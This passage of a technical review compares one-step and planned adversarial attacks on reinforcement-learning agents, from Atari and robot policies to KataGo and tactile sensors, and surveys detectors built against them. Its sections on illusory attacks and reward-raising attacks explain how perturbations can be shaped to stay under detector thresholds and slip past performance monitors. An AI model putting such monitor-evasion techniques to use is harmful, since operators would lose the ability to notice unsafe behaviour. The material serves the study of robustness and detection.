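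An attacker who lacks the victim's parameters can also compute perturbations on a substitute policy. Huang and colleagues trained substitutes on the same game as the victim, which requires the training environment but no queries to the victim. Xiao's group also trained substitutes to imitate the victim's outputs, which requires queries. In TORCS, perturbations computed on these imitators did more damage than those computed on separately trained policies.

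### Predicting the victim from watched play

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) gives the attacker much less knowledge and access. The attacker records 500 episodes of the victim's play and trains a network to predict the victim's next action, or its next ten, from recent observations and actions. It can't query the victim, use the training environment or find out how the victim learned.

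| Game | Next action predicted correctly | Next ten actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

The attacker computes perturbations against this network and applies them to the victim. In CartPole, these perturbations changed the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size did, but in all three games they lowered the score barely more than the noise did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare every score-lowering attack with random noise, and that earlier work had failed to do so.

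Two years earlier, Kos and Song had compared crafted perturbations with noise and found the crafted ones about ten times as effective. The size of the perturbations may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao's group needed an L2 size of about 0.8 to make a Pong policy fail, and at least 4 in Space Invaders. Spread evenly over 84 by 84 pixels, these sizes come to about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel. That is 10 to 50 times the per-pixel change that often halved the return in the tests by Huang's group. Noise that strong may confuse an undefended policy. A perturbation also loses some of its advantage over noise when it is computed on an imperfect copy of the victim. The result from Zhao's group therefore probably doesn't extend to white-box attacks with small budgets, since random noise did very little in most of the Atari tests of PA-AD.

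Recordings of normal play are least informative about what the victim does after it has been perturbed. The attacks weakened as they continued, and Zhao's group suspects that the victim had entered states missing from the recordings. This matters especially to planners, because they have to know what the victim will do after the first few perturbations.

Zhao's group also tested a "time-bomb" attack, in which the attacker alters a single frame to change the victim's action several steps later. The attacker needs only momentary access. Although they plan ahead, the attack isn't sequential because they interfere only once. The tests allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, almost a third of the range from black to white, but the success rate still varied between games and victims. It was consistently above 70% only with changes larger than 0.7. The goal was also fairly easy, because almost any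 departure from the victim's usual course will alter some later actions.

### Learning from safe demonstrations

An attacker who wants to cause accidents may not know the safety rules the victim follows. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, showed that 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour can be enough to make up for this. The attacker builds three models:

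1. A *danger score* distinguishes the states in the recordings from the states that the attacker's own policy visits in a similar environment. States that the safe controller avoids tend to score high.
2. A *substitute policy* learns to do the task while avoiding high scores.
3. A *prediction model* learns from the recordings how each action changes the next observation.

During the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

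score(f(o, π̂(o + δ))).

Here o is the current observation, π̂ is the substitute policy and f is the prediction model. f receives the unaltered o because tampering with the observation doesn't move the robot.

The attacker never queries the victim while building the models or searching for perturbations. It needs live access to the observations, an environment that matches the victim's task, and the reward for that task. The attacker searches one step ahead and starts over at the next step, so this is a one-step attack.

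Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated driving and flying tasks, with three budgets each. It caused more safety violations than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 cases. One simulated drone broke no safety rules without an attack, but under the largest budget it broke one in an average of 256 steps per episode, out of at most 300. In a driving simulator, the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to about 12 per episode, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. An operator who monitored only the return could easily miss the change.

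Attacks that used recordings of a different policy for the same task typically caused about as many violations as attacks that used recordings of the victim. Keeping a controller's own data secret therefore offers little protection if someone else has published recordings of a similar controller.

Fan's group also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under this attack, and in none of 5 runs under random noise with the same per-step budget. The attacker altered the compressed camera data inside the robot's perception software rather than trying to fool the camera itself, so an attacker would first have to break into the software.

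### Opponents that exploit a policy's habits

An opponent can mislead a policy without tampering with its data, because the policy observes what the opponent does. Gleave and colleagues (2019) studied this in simulated contests between humanoid robots, where the attacker controls one robot. The attacker's decision process has the same form as in a planned attack on observations, except that its actions are ordinary moves. The attack is sequential because the reward comes only at the end of the game, so the attacker learns moves that work together.

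In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An adversary trained to play the blocker fell to the ground and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The researchers then hid the adversary's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it did worse than usual against a normal blocker. The adversary had been winning by changing what the runner saw, not by physically obstructing it.

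The attack was less reliable when the adversary had less freedom. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary knelt instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims. It also did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim observes the opponent's joints as 15 numbers instead of 24, which may give the adversary less to manipulate.

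Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers trained a new adversary against the updated runner, the new one won at least as often as the first had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner. This exploited a different kind of weakness, which suggests that the update had fixed more than the runner's response to one opponent.

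### Beating superhuman Go programs

The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but couldn't read its parameters. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training it took 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), which is 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

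A second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million search steps per move. The adversary isn't a strong player in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

These games show how far apart V and U can be. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its estimate resembles V because it learned from games against itself, where it had not learned to recognise this trap as a threat. U, its true chance against an opponent who would complete the trap, must already have been low for many moves. The adversary's advantage came from a plan it had learned in training, not from searching further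 ahead during the game, since giving it more than 600 search steps per move didn't help.

A person can also carry out the plan without access to the victim's network. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. The trained adversary did less well against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it chose its moves based on how KataGo would reply.

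KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games, from December 2022, in positions where an opponent was setting the ring trap. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 search steps per move. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 steps per move. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate now required more computing than it had against the original KataGo.

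The weakness survived later updates too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring-building adversary won 65% of games against a version from December 2023. The developers added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, but yet another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which used 65,536 search steps per move. **An update can make a learned attack stale without removing the weakness behind it.**

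### Objects left in place

An attacker who leaves an object behind doesn't have to read data, stay connected or compute anything during the attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomTac*, hid thin magnets under ordinary-looking labels to deceive a robot's sense of touch. (They are not the group that developed the learned adversary.)

The attacked sensors contain a magnet in a soft layer above several magnetic field detectors. Pressure moves the magnet, and software converts the change in the field into a force reading. The software can cancel interference from devices such as earphones by subtracting neighbouring detectors' readings from each other, because a distant source affects them almost equally. A small magnet close to the sensor affects each detector differently, so part of its field remains after the subtraction and the software converts it into a false force reading.

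The attacker needs to know the sensor's model and have brief access to an object that the robot will handle, but doesn't need access to the robot. The researchers designed the tag from 882 measurements on a sensor of the same model, without using any knowledge of the robot's software.

On a robot arm, a tag that added false force to the force reading made the gripper stop closing too soon and drop a box. A tag that reduced the reading made the gripper crush the box. A humanoid robot pushed over a vase when its reading was similarly reduced. In further tests with added false force, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time if the gripper landed within 8 mm of the intended spot.

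These robots used fixed force thresholds, so the experiments don't show how a learned policy would respond. Designing the tag also involved no planning of the robot's later movements. The tag only had to produce a false reading, and the controller squeezed until that reading was high enough.

An attacker could plan such an object more carefully. Suppose someone puts up a poster beside a road, where a car's camera will record it in dozens of successive frames. Printed patterns could plausibly work over that many frames, since Xiao and colleagues cite research by Evtimov and colleagues showing that adversarial patterns can withstand changes in lighting and viewing angle. One designer might take frames from a normal drive and choose the pattern that most disturbs the steering on average. Another might simulate the whole drive with each candidate pattern in place and choose the one that gives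 the lowest return. The simulation includes the way an early steering error changes the car's later views of the poster, so the second designer can use a small drift to prepare a larger one. **Both attacks are single-shot to deploy, but the second designer has planned over the whole trajectory.**

Xiao's group used a similar approach to alter the surroundings. They looked for changes of up to 10% in a road's friction and bumps, or in a robot's weight distribution, that would bring the victim to a chosen state at a chosen time. In the racing simulator, the target might be a position off the road. They compared random search with a reinforcement learner whose reward rose as the victim got closer to the target. On Hopper, the learner reduced the final distance to the target from 1.89 to 0.0017. Planning helped much less in the racing simulator, where the distance fell only from 25.0 to 22.8.

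Xiao's group considers changes to the surroundings a more realistic threat than tampering with observations or actions, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's software. But an attacker who designs an object in advance still needs a good simulation of the victim and its surroundings, and can't correct the object if the real drive differs from the simulation.

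## On equal terms, which kind does more damage?

In theory, the best planned attack does at least as much damage as any one-step attack with the same access and budget. But researchers can only test the planned attacks they manage to build, and some of these do less damage than a simple gradient attack. In experiments that hold most other things equal, planning usually adds damage, though the amount ranges from almost nothing to most of the victim's return.

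### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both attackers should face the same victim, with the same access to it, and attack the same number of steps. They should also have the same budget, set either per step or in total. If both have the same per-step budget and attack at every step, the planner can gain only by using one perturbation to prepare for another. If they have the same total budget instead, the planner can also gain by saving it for better moments. That second advantage needs much less foresight, since a one-step attacker with a simple timing rule could get some of it too.

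Computing effort is the hardest thing to equalise. A gradient attack needs no training, whereas Sun and colleagues trained the director in their PA-AD attack for 5 million frames, nearly as long as the 6 million for which its DQN victims had trained. In their robot experiments, they trained 50 PA-AD adversaries and reported the strongest, but for Robust Sarsa they chose the best of 30 learned value functions. Taking the best of many attempts is a sensible way to find a victim's worst case, but it favours whichever attack gets more attempts.

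The number of episodes matters as well. When Sun and colleagues tested a one-step gradient attack on a Breakout policy over 1,000 episodes, the average score was 86 and the standard deviation was 104. With ten episodes, the standard error would have been about 33 points, enough to hide most differences between strong attacks.

### The same total, spent evenly or unevenly

The cleanest early test comes from Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their attackers altered the victim's actions, not its observations. Counting steps from the present, the myopic attacker looks for the perturbation δ₁ that minimises

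R(s₁, a₁ + δ₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + R(s₃, a₃) + …, with ‖δ₁‖ ≤ b.

R is the reward, and b is a per-step budget. The later actions have no perturbations, so this is a one-step attack, and the attacker solves the same problem again at the next step. The look-ahead attacker chooses perturbations for a window of H steps together, minimising

R(s₁, a₁ + δ₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H + δ_H) + R(s_{H+1}, a_{H+1}) + …, with ‖(δ₁, …, δ_H)‖ ≤ B.

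B is the total budget for the window. After each step, the look-ahead attacker subtracts what it has used from B, shortens the window by one step and plans again. To match the budgets, Lee and colleagues set the myopic attacker's budget per step to b = B/H. With B = 5 and H = 5, for example, the myopic attacker can change every action by up to 1, while the look-ahead attacker can divide the total of 5 among the steps in any way.

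The experiments used windows of 5 and 10 steps, with ten episodes for each condition. In the main task, Lunar Lander, the victim must land a small spacecraft using vertical and sideways thrusters. Double DQN is a variant of DQN.

| Task | Victim's training | Total budget B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 3, 4, 5 | With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack worked; with B = 5, both worked, but look-ahead did far more damage |
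| Lunar Lander | Double DQN | 3, 4, 5 | Look-ahead stronger; both attacks did more damage than against PPO |
| Bipedal Walker | PPO | 7, 8, 9 | Look-ahead generally stronger, though the myopic attack sometimes worked too |
| Bipedal Walker | Double DQN | 3, 4, 5 | Look-ahead stronger |
| Hopper and Walker | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | Look-ahead generally stronger; the myopic attack failed in some episodes |
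| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | Look-ahead generally stronger, but the myopic attack already did serious damage at B = 2 |

On Lunar Lander, the look-ahead attack's lead over the myopic one grew as the budget rose from 3 to 5. When Lee and colleagues tried a wider range of budgets on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, the lead eventually stopped growing in some cases and disappeared in others. The look-ahead attack never did worse on average than the myopic one.

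Uneven spending alone could produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has to change an action by at least 2 to do any harm, and that the window is five steps long:

| Total budget | Harmful changes if spent evenly | Harmful changes if spent freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |

As the budget grows, the attacker that spreads it unevenly at first extends its lead, then loses it once the attacker that spreads it evenly can make a harmful change at every step. Neither attacker in this example needs to know how one step affects the next.

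The design of the look-ahead algorithm also suggests that how the attacker uses its budget explains much of the result. To plan, the attacker runs a copy of the environment forward using the victim's *unaltered* actions, so it never sees where its own perturbations would lead. In the earlier example of the car and the ditch, the simulated car would stay in the middle of the lane, and the attacker wouldn't discover that a second nudge to the right at the edge does enormous damage. The attack is still sequential, because each perturbation depends on how much of the budget the attacker wants to keep for later, but it solves only part of the planning problem that the formula describes.

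It can also divide its budget unevenly for no reason. Suppose all five steps in a window look equally good and B is 5. Under the version of the budget rule that spreads perturbations more widely, the published procedure allocates about 2.24 to the first step, then 1.38, 0.80, 0.41 and 0.17. The first perturbation is more than twice as large as any the myopic attacker can make. Testing an attacker that divides its budget unevenly but doesn't look ahead would have shown how much this matters. The experiment's random attack doesn't show this, because it had the same limit at every step as the myopic attack.

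Lee and colleagues also tried a budget rule that concentrates the attack into fewer, larger perturbations, but it usually did less damage. On Lunar Lander, the concentrated attack tended to switch off the vertical thrusters, which the victim could often restart before it crashed. More frequent, smaller perturbations left the victim no time to recover.

The comparison is also unequal in access and computing. Both attackers know the victim's parameters, but only the look-ahead attacker needs a copy of the environment in exactly the current state. In this implementation, it gets one by replaying every earlier action at each new step.

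### When a gradient attack beats a planner

He and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of attacks. Their own, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), is the history-based attack mentioned earlier. It uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to look back over three windows, of 5, 10 and 20 steps. A second component estimates each perturbation's *advantage*, meaning how much more it achieves for the attacker than is typical in that situation. If Q is the estimated value of using this perturbation and V is the typical value, the advantage is A = Q − V. AAT then uses

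A / (1 + λ|A|),

where λ is a positive constant, so that a few wildly overestimated advantages can't dominate the training.

AAT learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of other attacks, most of them one-step or timed attacks and a fifth of them random noise. Once trained, it produces a perturbation in Breakout in 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 8.4 for the gradient attack. The 2.2 milliseconds doesn't include the time needed to record the episodes and train AAT.

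The table shows average scores for DQN victims over ten runs. In the black-box rows, the attackers computed their perturbations on a substitute policy.

| Game and access | No attack | One-step gradient | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, white-box | 355.83 | 34.30 | 46.35 | 6.56 |
| Breakout, black-box | 355.83 | 118.32 | 98.48 | 28.32 |
| Pong, white-box | 19.83 | −20.31 | −21.00 | −20.96 |
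| Pong, black-box | 19.83 | 18.38 | −10.31 | −18.34 |
| Chopper Command, white-box | 3,556 | 401 | 789 | 409 |
| Chopper Command, black-box | 3,556 | 2,015 | 894 | 569 |
| Seaquest, white-box | 2,385 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Seaquest, black-box | 2,385 | 290 | 178 | 80 |

The black-box results for Qbert and Space Invaders aren't usable. Nearly all the averages are identical to the white-box ones, and another table in the same paper gives AAT's black-box score against the Qbert DQN policy as 598.55 instead of 50.56.

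With white-box access, the gradient attack beat PA-AD in 14 of the 24 combinations of game and victim, and AAT beat the gradient attack in 21 of them. The differences are often small compared with the total damage. In Breakout, for example, the gradient attack cut the DQN victim's score by 90%, PA-AD by 87% and AAT by 98%.

He and colleagues argue that PA-AD is weak because it chooses each perturbation without using the previous ones. This is probably not the main reason. When the only budget is per step, the best attack needs memory only if the victim has memory or the attacker can't see the full state. These victims have some memory because they read four frames at a time, but that covers only a small part of AAT's 20-step history.

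A more likely reason is that PA-AD hadn't learned a good plan. The gradient attack computes a useful direction from the victim's own network at every step, while PA-AD's director must first learn which direction to choose.

The results from PA-AD's own developers support this explanation. In Breakout, Sun and colleagues attacked an A2C policy that normally scored 356. The one-step gradient attack reduced its score to 86, a version with momentum to 74, and PA-AD to 44, while the learned adversary left it at 353. Sun and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.0005, which across 28,224 numbers gives an L2 size of at most 0.084. He and colleagues allowed an L2 size of 1.5. If both groups scaled pixels from 0 to 1, that limit is about 18 times as large and allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Yet PA-AD left their A3C victim, trained with a method closely related to A2C, with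 a score of 54.

The two groups attacked different policies, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But an attack that gains nothing from 18 times the budget is probably far from the best possible one. PA-AD may have needed longer training or different settings in this experiment. **Its losses to the gradient attack are evidence about how hard planners are to train, not about the value of planning.**

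### The effect of access on the ranking

The ranking often changed when the attackers lost access to the victim's parameters. In Chopper Command, PA-AD did less damage than the gradient attack when both had this access, but much more when neither did. In Pong, the gradient attack made the victim lose nearly every point when it had access, but had almost no effect without it, while PA-AD still made the victim lose.

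He et al. suggest that gradient perturbations fit the substitute policy too closely. A planner's perturbations should have the same problem, but its plan is also partly about the game. Missing the ball in Pong loses a point under any policy, so knowing when to cause a miss is useful even if some of the perturbations fail. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### Is it the correlation over time?

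AAT's strong results could come from linking each perturbation to earlier ones, as He and colleagues argue, or just from finding better perturbations. Their most relevant test varied the length of the history AAT used on Hopper. The victim's return was 118 with windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, 583 when all three windows covered 5 steps, and 630 with windows of 2, 4 and 8 steps. A longer history clearly helped AAT in this test.

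But every version still had some history, and a history contains more than past perturbations. It also shows, for instance, how the victim has been responding and how objects are moving. Testing correlation itself would have required hiding the earlier perturbations and changing nothing else. The researchers also found that how the network processes its history matters. Replacing the three windows with ordinary attention, which still uses past steps, raised the return of one HalfCheetah victim from 26 to 51.

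*CIVA* (2026) provides a more direct test. Its victims use DreamerV3, which gives a policy a learned internal memory, so one altered frame can influence many later decisions. If correlated perturbations are especially harmful, the harm should show up here. The paper's new attack finds the perturbation that most lowers the victim's estimate of its future return, then blends it with the previous perturbation so that the pattern changes smoothly. On a simulated walker, the attack reduced the return by 26.07% with blending and 26.84% without it. Blending made the perturbations change less from frame to frame, but it didn't make them more damaging.

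Where the attack searched had a much larger effect. It normally combines 32 pixel patterns, which the attacker derives beforehand from perturbations that lowered the victim's estimates. With 32 random patterns instead, the loss of return fell to 6.9%. When the attack searched over all the pixels, without patterns or smoothing, the loss was 12.6%. These results make better optimisation a more likely explanation than correlation, at least for this attack.

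The same paper compares several attacks that can each change any pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. Each result is an average of only five episodes.

| Attack | Walker return | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| Maximal action difference | 935 | 7 |
| One fixed pattern on every frame | 731 | 18 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 |
| The paper's own attack | 704 | 3 |

On the walker, PA-AD beat maximal action difference but lost even to a fixed pattern. In Pong, it lost to maximal action difference. These results may understate what planning can do, because every attack in the paper could optimise only quantities that the victim's network computes, such as its value estimates, whereas PA-AD's director normally learns from the victim's actual rewards. It is more telling that the strongest attack in both columns is essentially a one-step attack, since apart from the smoothing, the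 attacker would choose the same perturbation if it were about to stop.

Larger budgets eventually narrowed the gap between attacks for Lee and colleagues, but they can also widen it. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attack that concentrates on vulnerable states had its largest lead over two gradient attacks at the higher budgets, especially on a four-legged robot. The paper didn't compare planned attacks with one-step attacks, but it shows that a better-aimed attack can gain more from extra budget, as long as the other attacks haven't already done all the damage they can.

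### When planning pays

Planning helps an attacker most when the attacker can change only some of the victim's actions, the victim recovers quickly from isolated errors, and serious harm takes several errors in a row. It also helps a lot when the attacker has a specific goal that no single action can achieve. The experiments with delayed sensor data in a driving simulator fit this pattern, though they compared the planner with random timing.

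Planning adds little when one-step attacks already do nearly all the possible damage. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the best one-step attack cut a DQN policy's score from 34 to 12, and the planning attack PA-AD cut it to 9. Sometimes the choice of one-step attack matters more than planning does. Against an A2C policy for Seaquest that normally scored 1,752, the gradient attack left 356 points, maximal action difference left 46 and PA-AD left 4. In Breakout, the gradient attack was the stronger of the two one-step attacks, leaving 86 points to maximal action difference's 304. An attacker who can try several one-step attacks and keep the best may therefore get most of the benefit of planning without training a planner.

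Planning gives the attacker no advantage if the victim recovers fully before every new perturbation, or if the attacker has only one perturbation left and no choice about when to use it. In practice, it also gives no advantage when the attacker has poor training data. He and colleagues trained a version of AAT only on episodes in which random perturbations had done limited damage. This planner reduced the Seaquest DQN policy's score only from 2,385 without an attack to 2,326, while the one-step gradient attack reduced it to 17.

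## Which kind is harder to detect?

A planned attack can be much harder to detect than a one-step attack, but only if the attacker plans for stealth as well as damage. Planned attacks that aim only to lower the agent's return have set off alarms about as reliably as one-step attacks. Longer attacks also provide more evidence to detectors that accumulate it over time.

### What a detector can compare

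A detector can compare each observation with normal data and flag a strangely speckled image or a speed the car never reaches. It can also predict each observation from the previous one and the action taken since, and flag a large prediction error. Finally, it can compare the victim's performance with what its owner expects.

Some detectors compare each observation with normal data but ignore how observations change over time. He et al. tested two such detectors on 1,000 states from each attack in three Atari games and concluded that their history-based attack, AAT, evades both. But a series of false frames can be implausible even if each frame looks normal.

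Suppose the lane-keeping car measures its distance from the centre of the lane, and an attacker can shift each reading by up to 20 cm. The attacker shifts one reading 20 cm to the right and the next 20 cm to the left. Each reading is plausible on its own, but together they imply that the car jumped 40 cm sideways in one time step.

In many systems, the next state is roughly A times the current state, plus the effect of the action and some noise. If the attacker adds δₜ to the observation at step t, then

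prediction error = noise + δₜ − A·δₜ₋₁.

The tampering leaves the error unchanged only if δₜ = A·δₜ₋₁, so the false displacement must change over time as a real one would. A one-step attacker has no reason to follow this rule and breaks it whenever the most harmful direction changes, but may still avoid detection by chance. For example, A is close to 1 for the car's sideways position, so an attacker who always adds the same 20 cm causes an error only at the first attacked step. Temporally coupled perturbations keep the error small for the same reason.

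The first false observation is the hardest to hide because it follows a true one. An attacker can avoid this problem by starting with the first observation of an episode, which the detector cannot predict, or by making the false readings drift from the true ones slowly enough for sensor noise to hide the change.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned this idea into a formal limit on the attacker. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in a normal episode, and let P′ be the same distribution under attack. An *ε-illusory attack* minimises the victim's return subject to

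KL(P ‖ P′) ≤ ε.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Here ε limits how detectable the attack is, not the size of a perturbation. If ε is zero, the attack is a *perfect illusory attack*, and no test of the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

The limit applies to whole sequences, so the attacker has to remember what it has already shown the victim and how the victim responded. These attacks are sequential because an attacker that ignored its own earlier interference couldn't keep what the victim sees consistent over time.

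A one-step task shows how much the limit weakens the attack. The victim starts in one of two states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, sees which one, and chooses an action. Without an attack, its average return is 1. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state and cuts the return to 0, but the victim then sees the rarer state in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. A perfect illusory attacker always misreports the rarer state and misreports the other state half the time. The victim then sees the rarer state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack, and its return falls to 1/6.

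For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks by showing the victim a mirror image of its true starting state. In their four tasks the starting states are symmetric, so the mirror image is just as likely as the original. The attacker then simulates the system from that false state, using the victim's actual commands, and shows the victim only the simulation. The real robot receives the same commands, but the victim gets no useful feedback from it. The attacker needs to know the system's dynamics and replace every observation.

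They also trained attackers that keep each perturbation within a budget. Training rewards these attackers for damage and penalizes them when a false observation differs from the one expected from the previous false observation and the victim's action. The penalty increases whenever the attack exceeds its detectability limit.

The detector in their tests learned how the system normally behaves, scored how unusual each step was and added up the scores. Its threshold flagged about 3% of normal episodes. The table shows average returns, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary and the learned illusory attack could both change scaled observations by up to 0.2 in L2 norm, while the perfect attack had a higher limit.

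| Task | No attack | Learned adversary | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The learned illusory attack did between two thirds and nearly all of the learned adversary's damage, and the detector flagged it about as often as normal operation. The perfect attack's damage varied more, from 96% of the learned adversary's in CartPole to 16% in Hopper. This attack makes no harmful choices after the first observation, so its damage depends on how badly the task goes without feedback.

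Planning alone doesn't hide an attack. The detector caught the learned adversary, which plans over the whole episode, almost every time. In CartPole, a simpler attack that needs no training and looks for minimum-size perturbations set off the alarm in 87% of episodes with a budget of 0.05, while lowering the return only from 500 to 485. The learned adversary set it off in 81% and lowered the return to 9. The detector was responding to broken dynamics, which an attack can cause without doing much harm.

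These illusory attackers had unusual advantages, because they knew the dynamics and the researchers matched their detectability limit to this detector's sensitivity. A different detector might do better. On HalfCheetah, the learned illusory attack set off no alarms, while normal episodes set off some, so a test for observations that are too easy to predict might reveal it.

Ten graduate students also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those in which the system seemed different from a normal example. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with an illusory attack and more than 80% of those with either of the other attacks. The group was small, and the test wasn't demanding, since the students marked a third of the normal videos too.

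*CIVA* uses the name "Illusory" for a weaker attack than the original, one that penalises each false frame for its distance from a predicted clean frame. The attacker handles each frame separately, so the small remaining errors may be inconsistent over time. Detection results for this version would be weak evidence of how detectable the original is.

### Predicted frames and denoising

Detectors can also use predictions when the observations are images. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network on a million frames per game to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. Their detector gives the victim's policy both the predicted frame and the observed one, and raises an alarm if the two lead to very different action probabilities. The agent can then act on the predicted frame instead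 of the observed one.

Lin's team tested the detector on five Atari games against the fast gradient sign method and two other gradient attacks, each perturbing a random half of the frames. All three are one-step attacks, although Lin had also led the work on the enchanting attack, which plans ahead. The detector generally did better than three methods that inspect one frame at a time. It also kept working through runs of 200 attacked frames, apparently because perturbations designed to fool the policy hardly affected the detector's predictions.

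The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker who did would have to start earlier to corrupt the frames used for the prediction, and that the extra attacked steps would make the attack easier to spot. This holds only if the early perturbations are detectable, which illusory attacks are designed to prevent. The method also needs accurate predictions, so it suits games and controlled indoor settings better than open roads.

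Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, provide a more direct comparison of one-step and planned attacks. Their detector is a network that learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations, and it raises an alarm when it reproduces the latest one badly. A second network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation. They tested the system on five simulated robots, with two policies for each, against four attacks:

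- The two one-step attacks were maximal action difference and a Q-guided attack.
- The two planned attacks were a learned adversary and the enchanting attack.

The detector missed fewer than 4% of the perturbed observations from each of the four attacks. The denoiser was trained only on the one-step attacks, but its errors were similar for the planned ones. With the defence running, a one-step attack produced the lowest return for six of the ten policies and a planned attack did for the other four, so planning only for damage gave an attacker no clear advantage.

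False alarms limit how an owner can use such a detector. It correctly classified at least 95% of observations on normal data, but a 5% error rate would cause 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. These do little harm if each alarm only triggers denoising, and the policies kept at least 91% of their normal return, but stopping the machine at every alarm would be impractical.

Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to fool the detector and the policy together. In the worst case, a one-step attack lowered the defended return by a further 28%. In other cases, the return was up to 63% higher than against attackers unaware of the defence. An attacker with more knowledge should never do worse, so these attackers probably hadn't found the best perturbations.

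### When the attack raises the reward

An attacker can fool a performance monitor without planning. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied policies trained with two separate scores, a reward for the task and a cost for breaking safety rules. The best safe policy earns the most reward possible while keeping its expected cost within a limit, so any policy that earns more must exceed the limit. An attacker who pushes the reward above that of the best safe policy is therefore certain to cause violations.

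The attack looks for the false observation that leads to the action with the *highest* Q-value. Like other Q-guided attacks, it is one-step. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward for speed but must stay under a speed limit and between two boundaries. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the safe area.

| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Safety cost, no attack | Safety cost, attacked |
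|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

In the first four tasks, a monitor that checks only for low reward would not have raised an alarm, even though violations multiplied. The maximal action difference attack, by contrast, lowered the reward but caused few violations, possibly because a robot that performs badly stays away from the danger zones.

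The attack isn't always hidden, though. In the last two tasks, the reward fell sharply. In Car-Run, the normal reward varies by only about 1 point, so an owner who had also set an upper limit would easily notice a rise of 64 points. Liu and colleagues reply that owners usually set only a lower limit, because it is hard to say when performance is too good. Monitoring violations directly is safer, but some violations, such as collisions, can be detected only after the harm has happened.

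### Replayed data and cancelled inputs

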